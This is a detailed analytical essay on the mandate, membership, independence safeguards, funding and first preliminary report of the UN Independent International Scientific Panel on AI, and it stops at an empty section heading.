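# The mandate and terms of reference of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI

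## What resolution 79/325 asks the Panel to do

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the Panel) is a body of 40 experts within the United Nations. The UN General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states, created it in August 2025 to report annually on what research shows about the opportunities, risks and impacts of artificial intelligence (AI). Members serve in their personal capacity, not as representatives of a government or an employer. The Panel makes no rules, and its reports are not binding. Its terms of reference, which set out what it must do, who sits on it and whom it reports to, take up little more than a page of General Assembly resolution 79/325.

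The proposal for a scientific panel came from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of experts that UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023 and that published *Governing AI for Humanity* in 2024. In The Strategist's *Unlocking AI’s potential for all through global collaboration*, members of the group explained that the panel, their first recommendation, would collect and analyse research and publish an annual report. Member states took up the idea in the Global Digital Compact, their September 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, in which they promised both a panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and other stakeholders. The President of the General Assembly then chose the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to lead the talks on the details, according to Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related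 process on defining AI Scientific Panel*. After a first draft and several revisions, the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025.

### Paragraph 1, clause by clause

Paragraph 1 of the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), lists nearly all of the Panel's tasks. Under clause (a), the Panel issues scientific assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The Assembly does not ask the members to run experiments, test AI models or collect their own data, but it does not forbid this either.

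The Panel's proposed task was wider at first. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which the co-facilitators wrote in February after their first consultations, also included horizon scanning, early warnings about fast-moving technologies and "targeted research" on gaps in countries' capacity. None of these tasks remained by August. The International Chamber of Commerce had pressed for part of this change in its comments on the zero draft (ICC, 2025), where it requested a clear statement that the Panel does no new research and only distils what already exists. The United Nations' *FAQ* still describes the Panel as an early-warning system. It can be one only in a limited sense, because it works from existing research and so can warn of a danger only after somebody else has studied it.

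The assessments cover "opportunities, risks and impacts". The elements paper and the zero draft had also listed AI's capabilities. Dropping capabilities from the list seems to have changed little in practice, since assessing a technology's risks requires describing what it can do, and the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) discusses capabilities at length.

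Clause (a) also asks the Panel to produce one summary report a year, and thematic briefs (shorter assessments of a single subject) when it thinks them necessary. Four principles guide this work: independence, scientific credibility and rigour, multidisciplinarity, and inclusive participation. The Assembly does not define or rank them. They can conflict, most obviously when wide consultation and careful review must both fit into the few months before a yearly deadline.

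Under clause (b), the Panel's members elect two Co-Chairs from among themselves, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three Vice-Chairs, considering geographical and gender balance. On 3 March 2026 they elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada, a computer scientist, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as Co-Chairs. In the zero draft, the Secretary-General would have appointed the chairs, and the developing countries' negotiating bloc wanted member states to elect the leadership, but the final text leaves the choice to the Panel's members.

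Clause (c) lets the Panel set up working groups as needed and "consult informally with external experts". Outsiders can therefore contribute without a seat or a formal role, and without the duty to disclose conflicts of interest that the Assembly imposes on candidates and members. Under the two remaining clauses, the Panel is to update the General Assembly up to twice a year and present its annual report at the Global Dialogue.

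### Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive

The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It should give evidence that bears on governments' choices without telling them which policy to adopt. The wording comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN-backed body that has assessed climate science since 1988 and describes its own work as relevant to policy, neutral about it and never prescriptive. During the negotiations, the *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), from the developing countries' bloc, asked for "policy-relevant" assessments and cited an IPCC scholarship scheme as a precedent. The word "non-prescriptive" was added later, in the revision of 4 June 2025, according to *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* by CADE, a civil-society project that followed the talks.

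To take a hypothetical example, the Panel may write that countries that oblige AI developers to report serious accidents learn of them sooner than countries that rely on voluntary reports, but it may not write that governments should oblige developers to report them. Evidence could show the first claim to be false. The second also depends on whether earlier warning is worth the burden on developers, which is for governments to judge.

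Much of a scientific report falls between the two. "If a government wants earlier warning, mandatory reporting works better" is conditional, and most readers would accept it as non-prescriptive. But a report that discussed mandatory reporting without its costs or the alternatives would push readers towards that policy, even if it never used the word "should". Governments can object to this in the IPCC because they approve the summary for policymakers, but they don't approve the Panel's report, so the Panel itself has to make sure the report stays non-prescriptive.

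### The military exclusion

The resolution confines the Panel to "the non-military domain" and rules out work on military uses of AI. This limit appears only in the preamble, where the Assembly sets out the background to its decisions, and not in the numbered paragraphs. But the drafting history makes it hard to dismiss the limit as mere background.

The co-facilitators issued their revisions under the same title as the final resolution. In rev2 of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), dated 4 June, the phrase "non-military domain" describes only the Global Digital Compact and places no express limit on the Panel. Rev3, dated 24 June, applies the phrase to the resolution itself, which "focuses on" non-military AI and "does not touch" its development or use for military purposes. A determined Panel could still have argued that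 the Assembly was describing only its own resolution and that the experts remained free to choose their subjects. Rev4, dated 17 July, ruled out that argument by extending the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" and changing "focuses on" to "limited to". The Assembly adopted this wording unchanged.

Much of AI is dual-use, meaning that the same system can serve civilian and military ends, but the resolution contains no test for such cases. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its network, a criminal break into it, or an army disable it.

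In February 2026, a few days before the Assembly appointed the members, Guterres took a question about AI in war zones such as Gaza (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). He named the "weaponization of AI" as a major concern and hoped the Panel would clarify which technologies exist and how people use them, so that the July Dialogue could discuss how to reduce the risks. This answer is hard to reconcile with the resolution, which keeps both the Panel and the Dialogue out of the military domain. The question was about war, though "weaponization" could also mean misuse by criminals or terrorists. In any case, a Secretary-General cannot widen a mandate that the General Assembly has set.

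The Panel took the stricter view. Under the heading "Scope of mandate", its July report excludes military applications and lethal autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without human control), quoting the preamble as its reason. It also excludes the abuse of chemical and biological technologies, but only where the risks are military. Yet on the same page, the Panel lists the malicious use of these technologies by non-State actors among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

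Together, the two passages suggest that the limits of the mandate depend on who uses AI, not on the technology itself. Under this reading, the mandate covers a terrorist group that uses AI to design a pathogen, but not an army that does the same. This rule is workable and probably the most that the text allows. The Panel can still address much of the dual-use problem, since it can describe what a model is able to do and how an individual might abuse it.

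It works less well for states that act through intelligence services, contractors or hired hackers. In a box on open-source AI, the July report cites an account by the AI company Anthropic of a cyber-espionage campaign that relied heavily on AI, which Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-backed group. Whether such an operation belongs to the "military domain" depends on how that term is defined, and neither the Assembly nor the "Scope of mandate" passage defines it.

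The UN discusses military AI separately, because the Panel's mandate excludes it. The General Assembly voted 167 to 5, with Russia and the United States among the five opposed, to convene informal exchanges between states in Geneva, according to the UN's record of the meeting. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also counts the Secretary-General's first report on AI in the military domain among the recent steps, but judges that many of these conversations are still exploratory. Governments therefore discuss the military uses of a dual-use system without a Panel assessment of those uses, even when the Panel has already studied the underlying model.

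### How much say governments would have

The Panel's size and tasks were settled fairly early in the drafting, but its link to governments took longer. The table draws on the drafts themselves and, for the earlier ones, on CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* and *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

| Text (2025) | Members | Tasks | Link to governments |
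|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | 20 on an Expert Committee and 40 on an Advisory Committee | Assess opportunities, risks, capabilities and impacts; identify capacity gaps and model biases; one annual report | Assembly elects the Advisory Committee; the Expert Committee, which the Secretary-General appoints, oversees all outputs |
| Rev1, 15 May | 40 | Synthesize and analyse existing research; one annual policy-relevant report; thematic briefs | A "Plenary on AI" under the Assembly discusses the Panel's work twice a year and gives it input |
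| Rev2, 4 June | 40 | Report now "non-prescriptive"; four principles added; no mention of working groups | One dialogue a year with the Assembly |
| Rev3, 24 June | 40 | Working groups and informal consultation of outside experts | Dialogue up to twice a year |
| Rev4, 17 July, and final text | 40 | As in rev3 | As in rev3, with the Panel's Co-Chairs answering to the Assembly's plenary |

A proposed Plenary on AI would have given governments a standing body through which to comment on the Panel's work, but the proposal lasted less than three weeks. The final text instead requires the Co-Chairs to brief the Assembly and "hear views", though the Panel has no obligation to revise its work in response.

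Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations and later joined the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that the developing countries wanted a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the Panel on administration and governance, and more involvement in nominating the experts. The Global North "fervently opposed" any channel that might carry government influence. Both positions were reasonable, since governments tend to trust and use assessments from institutions in which they had some part, but scientists lose credibility if the governments they inform can pressure them. Oweke recalls broad agreement that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies.

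"Tenuous" understates what the bloc had asked for in public. In its statement of 14 March 2025, the G77 called for an intergovernmental structure with a plenary of government representatives at the top, a leadership elected by member states, and independent scientists in the working groups underneath. That is close to the IPCC's design. Oweke may have in mind the position the bloc had retreated to by the summer, though in June it was still refusing to support the draft, as Global Partners Digital (2025) reported. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records the statements made when the Assembly adopted the text. Iraq, speaking for the bloc, pointed to its "considerable flexibility", while Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the Panel's scientific independence.

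The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group at the University of Oxford, suggested one compromise, a council of 40 member states that could review the annual report and add footnotes to it, but not rewrite it. Governments could have recorded their objections in the footnotes, and readers could have seen who objected to what. The negotiators did not take up the idea, and the Global North got most of what it wanted on the Panel's link to governments.

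### What the text leaves out

The resolution contains no rules of procedure for the Panel. It sets no quorum, voting rule, procedure for outside review of drafts or standard for which evidence counts. Oweke's explanation is that governments could not agree on a fuller set of principles and settled for a vague text out of political expediency. In the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, a plenary of all member states decides such matters, including how a report is prepared and approved. Those procedures are slow, and an IPCC assessment cycle lasts six to seven years. The Panel has to report every year, so it could hardly have copied them whole, but it did need rules of its own.

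The resolution even leaves open whether the Panel's leaders or all its members should write the rules. Oweke assigns the job to the Co-Chairs and Vice-Chairs. But when the Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026, the United Kingdom's representative urged them all to agree "between themselves" on how to write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish the result, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

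The Assembly also does not name anyone who must approve a report. Under the zero draft, an Expert Committee would have overseen all outputs, but that committee was dropped along with the two-tier structure. The United Nations states that the Panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". This fits the principle of independence, but it does not specify whether a report needs the support of all 40 members, a majority, or only the Co-Chairs.

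The same gap affects dissent. In a disclaimer in its July report, the Panel states that the content represents "a broad consensus", that no member need endorse every point, and that the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement". The wording is nearly the same as in the Advisory Body's 2024 report, including "unilateral" where one would expect "unanimous", although the Advisory Body claimed only "a majority consensus". Such a disclaimer lets members sign without accepting every sentence, which may be the only way to get 40 people to agree on a text in a few months. However, it does not show which findings members disputed or how many objected.

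## How the forty members were appointed and what protects their independence

The Assembly let the Panel write its own rules and approve its own reports, so it matters a lot who the 40 members are, who employs them, and who funds and staffs their work. The appointments of February 2026 were the first test of the resolution's provisions on these points.

### From the open call to the vote

Under paragraph 3, the Secretary-General runs a public call with published criteria and recommends 40 names, and the General Assembly appoints the members. Guterres opened the call on 25 September 2025 and closed it on 31 October. Under the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, applicants for the unpaid positions filled in an online form and emailed a CV of at most three pages, in English. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, so about one applicant in 65 got a seat.

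Governments could nominate candidates, and the Secretary-General had to give their nominations "due consideration", but no government had a right to a seat. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates first: UNESCO, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* calls this review independent. It may have been independent of governments, but all three bodies belong to the UN system and now supply staff to the Panel Secretariat. The selection criteria have no published weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much expertise, nationality or gender counted in a particular case.

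The Assembly voted on 12 February 2026, after the United States asked for a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 states voted in favour, Paraguay and the United States voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote. Desmarais reports in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* that Russia, China and European states voted in favour.

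The US representative, Lauren Lovelace, registered a "strong objection" to the Panel "as currently constituted", but her reasons concerned the UN's role, not the candidates, two of whom were American. She called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel cannot make rules, so the charge of regulation fits it poorly. The charge applies slightly better to the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss policy, though the Dialogue cannot bind anyone either.

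Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because it had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative cited the expert's close links to Russian institutions, including a role "managing a leading State-owned bank", and a possible conflict of interest. The Russian member is Andrei Neznamov, whose UN biography lists him as managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and as chair of the country's national AI ethics commission. He does have links to Russian institutions, but he manages one area of the bank's work, not the whole bank.

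The Assembly voted on the 40 names as a single list, so Ukraine could not oppose one candidate without withholding its vote from the other 39. Mexico praised the selection but regretted that anyone had called a vote "on the list as a whole". The UN's record contains no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia.

### Forty members from 37 countries

The list stays within the limits in paragraph 3. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, the maximum for one nationality, and 34 other countries have one each. Judging by the short biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, no employer exceeds the limit of two, which Princeton University and ETH Zurich both reach. None of the biographies describes a current UN employee. The panel has 19 women and 21 men.

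Europe has 13 members, counting Russia and Türkiye. Asia has 11, Africa eight, Latin America and the Caribbean four, North America three and Australia one. But nationality is only a rough measure of geographical balance, because scientists move. Seven members work at a US university and another has retired from one, yet only two of these eight sit on the Panel as Americans. Four of the eight members from African countries hold posts at universities in Europe or North America. They may still know conditions at home very well. Tegawendé Bissyandé, for example, is a professor in Luxembourg who co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. Even so, limiting how many members share a nationality does little to stop membership from clustering in the institutions of a few rich countries.

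The criteria also call for an interdisciplinary perspective. Most members are computer scientists, but the list includes a philosopher, a physician, an economist, two physicists, a scholar of children's rights and a journalist.

Paragraph 3 excludes only UN employees. During the negotiations, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a stricter design. It called for a core committee of experts "with no direct ties to either industry or government" and would have allowed up to three people with industry ties in each working group. This would have kept company employees off the core committee while letting the working groups draw on their knowledge. The Assembly instead limited the number of members from any one employer, which does not limit the number from one industry.

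### Personal capacity and the three-year term

The members serve in their personal capacity and do not speak for their governments or employers. Under its disclaimer, the July report may not be read as the official position of any body to which a member belongs.

The resolution does not give the members a legal status. Members of UN expert bodies are usually "experts on mission", the UN's standard status for people who carry out a task for it without joining its staff. Under a 2002 bulletin of the Secretary-General, ST/SGB/2002/9, experts on mission sign a declaration that they will not seek or accept instructions about their duties from any government or other source outside the UN. They also may not use their position for private gain. A 1946 convention gives them immunity from legal process for what they say and write in the course of the mission, which would help protect panel members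 if a wealthy company sued over their assessment of its products. However, the declaration covers only instructions from outside the UN, so it would not protect a scientific panel against instructions from the UN itself.

Members serve in a personal capacity, but the UN doesn't pay them, so they still rely on their employers for their salaries. Some also hold government roles. Yutaka Matsuo, for example, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. A member in this position can keep a promise to take no instructions and still know which findings the government or company would prefer.

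The 40 terms began on 12 February 2026 and all end on 11 February 2029. The resolution neither allows nor forbids reappointment. It also does not stagger the terms or set a procedure for filling a vacancy or removing a member. The lack of a removal procedure probably helps independence, since a government that dislikes a report has no ready way to get rid of the people who wrote it. Leaving reappointment open is less helpful, because members who want a second term will depend on the Secretary-General for a recommendation and on governments for their votes, which gives them an incentive to please both. A single non-renewable term would have removed that incentive, but the panel would then have lost all 40 members' experience on the same day.

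Under paragraph 12, the Assembly "may" consider whether the Panel's terms of reference should continue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session. That session opens in September 2027, about 17 months before the first members' terms end, and closes five months before they do. By the time of the review, the Assembly should have seen two annual reports. If it takes no action, the natural reading is that the Panel would continue, since the resolution has no expiry date. But the Assembly could also rewrite or end the mandate, so members who want the Panel to survive have some reason not to antagonise the governments that will decide, even though no government can instruct them.

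### What members must disclose

Under paragraph 2, every candidate must give "full disclosure of all conflicts of interest". These "could include financial, professional and personal interests" that may affect impartiality or independence. Candidates disclose them as part of the nomination, and those the Assembly appoints must keep doing so throughout their term. They also commit to taking a substantial part in meetings, drafting and review.

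The paragraph does not specify who receives the declarations or require anyone to publish or check them. It also has no recusal rule to keep members out of work on subjects in which they have an interest. In its FAQ, the United Nations says that the disclosure duty and members' service in a personal capacity help keep the Panel's advice impartial, but this is a modest safeguard if nobody examines the declarations.

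In practice the UN may have done more than the text requires. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, a commentary on overlapping appointments in AI safety, writes that candidates' declarations were assessed before nomination and that mitigation, including recusal, followed where necessary. Kahl presents this as an example of good practice. If the account is right, some members may already be staying out of certain subjects, but there is no public list of those members or subjects.

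The members' biographies show a good deal about where conflicts of interest could arise. The table lists the members whose biographies include a current role in a company.

| Member | Role in a company |
|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, Ethiopia | Leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
| Joëlle Barral, France | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind |
| Maximilian Nickel, Germany | Research director at Meta |
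| Silvio Savarese, Italy | Chief scientist at Salesforce |
| Andrei Neznamov, Russia | Managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank |
| Román Orús, Spain | Co-founder and chief scientific officer of Multiverse Computing |
| Tuka Alhanai, United Arab Emirates | Founding partner at Ghamut, an AI services firm |
| Awa Bousso Dramé, Cabo Verde | Chief executive of CoastGIS |

Jian Wang of China founded Alibaba Cloud, Vukosi Marivate of South Africa co-founded Lelapa AI, and Piotr Sankowski of Poland co-founded MIM Solutions. A published declaration of interests would show whether they still own shares in these companies.

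Oweke counts four members with primary positions at large US technology firms, which matches the first four rows, and doubts that the Panel can be kept free of those firms' influence. He notes that some of those firms have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees. The worry is fair, and governments broadly shared it during the negotiations. But company researchers know things about the most advanced models that few academics can observe, and four members out of 40 cannot carry a decision by themselves. The risk is greater in a small working group, where one company employee may be the only person with detailed knowledge of the subject, so recusal rules matter most there.

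A Panel member's interests can include earlier reports, grants and advisory posts as well as company ties, and any of these could affect how the member reads the evidence. Kahl's commentary is mainly about Bengio, who has also chaired the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, and who sits on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British research-funding programme. That programme awarded LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded, up to £697,756 over 21 months. A British minister told the House of Lords that the advisory board has no role in choosing which projects get money, but did not answer the question about board members' declarations and recusals. Kahl addresses these points to the institutions and makes no allegation against Bengio.

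### The critics' case for publication

A week after the Panel released its July report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the Panel had not shown that it was independent. They compared it with three established bodies. The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the European Union, puts each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization (WHO) discloses its experts' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

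The researchers want the Panel to follow the European Medicines Agency because the Panel itself warns about concentrated power in AI. They add that disclosure alone is not enough and call for a standing conflict-of-interest committee with recusal rules. The IPCC is the most telling of the three examples because it shows that a respected scientific body can keep declarations private while having a known committee that reads them. The assessment that Kahl describes may serve the same purpose, but it took place before the appointments. The duty to disclose lasts for three years, and a member can change jobs or buy shares at any time.

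Tucker and colleagues say that the missing information "is not evidence of capture". Their own article is an example of itemised disclosure. A note at the end discloses that Dignum sat on the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel, and another that the outlet, Tech Policy Press, has received money from the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation linked to one of the Panel's donors. Readers can consider both facts and still find the argument sound.

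A more serious accusation followed on 25 September 2026, when the British newspaper Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*. Ahmed (2026) reported that the Panel has "close ties" to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, AI companies the Panel assessed. According to the newspaper, the UN then acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

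A donor with money in an AI company has an interest in what a UN body publishes about that company, and readers ought to know about it. But a tie between the Panel and such a donor does not show that the donor asked for anything, or that any member changed a finding to please the donor. Acknowledging conflicts is not an admission of bias either, since Paragraph 2 requires experts to disclose the conflicts they are expected to have. The report is more damaging to the UN's handling of disclosure. If the public learns about a conflict from a newspaper and not from the Panel, it will reasonably wonder what else the declarations contain.

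### Who pays for the Panel and who staffs it

In paragraph 10, the Assembly asks the Secretary-General to provide staff support "within existing resources and mandates", which in UN budget language means that it added no money for the work. When Guterres presented his list in February 2026, a journalist pointed out that the UN expected to run out of cash in July, when the Panel's first report was due. Guterres replied that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding" for a purpose of global interest, and that member states were obliged to pay their dues. The Assembly eased part of the problem at the end of June. Guterres explained in the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report* that it had agreed, on a trial basis, that the UN no longer had to return unspent funds it had never received.

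The shortage makes paragraph 11 more important, because there the Assembly encourages states, the private sector, financial institutions, foundations and other donors to support the Panel and the Global Dialogue, for example by paying the travel costs of participants from developing countries. The only condition is that these voluntary contributions "are made public in the interest of full transparency". Nothing in the paragraph would stop an AI company from paying for the body that assesses its products, as long as the payment was public.

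The named donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund financed by the founder of eBay. Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel has not published the amounts, the conditions or the split between cash and in-kind support. They read paragraph 11 as requiring the contributions themselves to be public, not just the contributors' names, and theirs is the better reading. Without the amounts, readers cannot tell whether a donor paid for a few flights or half the budget.

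Spain is a donor with several other connections to the Panel, though there is no sign of wrongdoing. Its ambassador helped lead the negotiations on the resolution, a Spanish physicist sits on the Panel, and on the day of the appointments Spain offered to host the first in-person meeting. Tucker and colleagues propose pooled or ring-fenced contributions, so that nobody could connect one government's money with a particular piece of work. That would be a sensible protection for both Spain and the Panel. But three high-income governments and a fund built on technology wealth would still be supporting a body that warns about the concentration of AI in rich countries and companies, which Tucker and colleagues also point out is awkward.

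The dispute over the Panel Secretariat is partly about rivalry inside the UN. Oweke writes that UN bodies with overlapping mandates on AI compete for a shrinking pool of donor money and lobby governments to protect their territory. He says this is why member states did not want to place the Secretariat in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which brings together the UN bodies that work on the subject. Paragraph 10 names the working group but not the Office.

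Guterres nevertheless chose his Special Envoy, Amandeep Gill, who heads the Office, to coordinate the Secretariat, which also includes staff from ITU and UNESCO. This is consistent with the text, since paragraph 10 leaves the arrangements to the Secretary-General and the staff come from several parts of the UN. But it gives the Office a leading role that, according to Oweke, governments had wanted to deny it. Tucker and colleagues also object to the choice because the Office has its own policy mandate, and they ask for a firewall between the Secretariat and the scientific work.

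The UN replies that the Secretariat "does not direct the Panel's scientific work" and that the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings. It calls the Secretariat's role "enabling", but in the same answer it lists "other substantive support as requested by the Panel" alongside logistics and administration. Oweke, however, recalls that governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help. The members meet mostly online and most are new to UN procedure, so they are likely to request a good deal of support. Staff who prepare background papers or suggest outside experts can affect a report without reviewing its findings, and the resolution sets no limit on such help.

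## The preliminary report of July 2026 and its presentation to governments

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and had about four months to produce its first summary report before the Global Dialogue, which was due to open in Geneva on 6 July. The Panel had no rules of procedure when it started. The *Preliminary Report*, released on 1 July, has 58 pages and 386 references. It covers seven domains: AI science and its likely course; uses in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security, systems and the environment; human rights, information and democracy; culture, personal autonomy and child safety; and management, governance and reliability.

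The members worked mostly online, in more than 60 virtual meetings, and met in person once, for three days in Madrid in April. Bengio described the procedure to the General Assembly on 19 June (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*). The Panel formed a working group for each domain, and members ranked the groups they wanted to join. All members could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. After Madrid, a smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made the urgent decisions about the text. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, and answered to the Panel on content. According to the United Nations transcript of the launch, Ressa said the writing took about a month and a half.

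### Does a preliminary report count as the annual report?

The United Nations announced an "inaugural annual report" for July 2026. But on 19 June Bengio told the Assembly that the "first annual report" would come in 2027, and in its press release of 1 July the United Nations (2026) promised a "first comprehensive report", also for 2027. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, however, calls the 2027 report its "next annual report" on its website, which implies that the July report was the first.

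The website's reading, that the July report counts as the Panel's annual report, is the better one. The resolution requires one summary report a year and sets no minimum length or coverage. The July report meets that requirement because it draws together existing research on opportunities, risks and impacts, and the Panel presented it to the Global Dialogue. If it did not count, the Panel would have issued no annual report in 2026, and its first would arrive 15 months after the Assembly appointed the members.

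"Preliminary" is still a fair description of the report. The Panel states that it did not try to cover every opportunity and risk, and it left wider consultation with outside experts for later. Bengio spoke only of "potentially" setting up a mechanism for that consultation. The Assembly's tight timetable explains much of this. The Panel will again have less than a year to prepare its next report, which is due in May 2027.

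### Consensus and disagreement

The Panel describes its task as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements". The same page includes the disclaimer about a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full.

The resolution does not specify who must approve a report, but Bengio's account to the Assembly partly explains how the Panel handled approval. In Madrid, the members discussed what would happen if one of them objected so strongly to a conclusion that the whole report stalled. They agreed that each member would read the finished text and decide whether to sign off, and that the report would end with a note of any disagreement. No member could veto the majority's view, and none used the option to dissent.

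This rule is sensible, but the Panel left it out of the report, so readers who find no dissent cannot tell that members could have recorded it. The rule is also blunt, because a member who doubts one finding among hundreds will probably still sign.

Ressa called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", and at the launch described it as the minimum all members agree on. That description is hard to reconcile with the disclaimer, which would be unnecessary if all 40 members accepted every point. Her description also implies that anyone who disagreed wanted stronger warnings, when some members may have found the warnings too strong.

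Tucker and colleagues objected that the Panel had smoothed over its disagreements instead of making them visible. They misquote the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", which would mean that all 40 members rejected at least one point. The actual wording is that no member "is expected to" endorse every point. Their objection does not depend on the misquotation, and it is right about disagreements between members, none of which appear in the report.

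The report covers disagreements between researchers more fully on the economy than on the future of AI. On the economy, it sets conflicting studies side by side. One found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect. On the future of AI, the Panel lists possible trajectories from larger models to self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration", and the main obstacles it mentions are shortages of energy and data. At the launch, Bengio said that some researchers think progress has reached a plateau, but that there was no evidence for this. The report could have included that view and the reasons for rejecting it.

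The Panel lists seven subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including the effects of AI on jobs and on the environment. Tucker and colleagues ask it to go further and use "calibrated" language, in which the Panel would rate its confidence in each finding on a fixed scale, so that readers could tell strong evidence from weak within the same subject.

### Method and developers' evidence

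Tucker and colleagues also ask how the Panel chose and ranked its topics. They argue that it gives prominence to catastrophic risk and frontier AI (the most capable models), and that this matches the research of some of its best-known members. They object that readers cannot tell whether a topic is prominent because it is important or because of who sits on the Panel. They do not doubt the integrity of those well-known members.

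The complaint about emphasis is weaker than the complaint about method. The Panel devotes two of its seven domains to human rights, information, culture and children, and it describes harms from systems already in use, such as machine translation into Tigrinya that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". On method, Bengio had told the Assembly that the whole Panel chose the seven themes as the most pressing for policy, but this does not explain how it weighed the evidence within them. At the same session, the United Kingdom asked whether the Panel would publish its methodology, and the Co-Chairs did not address this in their closing replies.

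The third objection, from Tucker and colleagues, is that the Panel's claims about AI capabilities rest heavily on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence". The Panel itself warns that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

This is fairer for some claims than for others. The estimate of how quickly AI agents are progressing to longer tasks comes from METR, and many of the benchmark scores come from Epoch AI. Both are research organisations outside the AI companies. However, a box on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model relies heavily on Anthropic's own announcement.

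Some of this is unavoidable under the mandate, because the Panel works from existing research and often only the developer can study a model before its release. The Panel notes that AI lacks the independent testing that exists for medicines and aircraft, but it does not explain how it accounted for the developers' interests. It could at least have marked the figures that companies reported about their own products.

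### What the Panel gains and loses without government approval

Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, which Tucker and colleagues call the IPCC's "sharpest independence problem". They find it unclear whether states can filter the Panel's reports in a similar way. States have no formal power to do so, and the Panel says it had full discretion over the content.

Bengio defended this separation at the launch, arguing that mixing facts with preferences distorts the truth. He gave the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary as an example and said that people who had seen it advised the Panel to keep science and policy apart.

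Because governments did not have to approve the report line by line, the Panel could publish it quickly. It came out on 1 July with figures from as late as May. Governments also could not remove sentences they disliked. The Panel writes, for example, that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. It also cites a study of 37 countries in which language models gave more favourable ratings to countries with tighter control of the media. Several governments would have had reason to object to that finding if their approval had been required.

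Governments did not approve the Panel's report line by line, so none has committed itself to the findings. A government that has approved a summary in this way cannot easily dismiss it later, and other negotiators can quote it as common ground. The United States, where many of the leading AI developers are based, also voted against the appointment of the Panel's members.

An Agence France-Presse journalist raised a related worry at the launch, saying that the IPCC had spent years describing the science and "it didn't work". Bengio replied that the Global Dialogue has the political task, and that scientists can still argue for policies outside the Panel. The Panel's arrangement is probably the better trade-off for AI, because a long approval process would produce an agreed text about models that developers had already replaced.

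### Where the Panel comes close to prescribing policy

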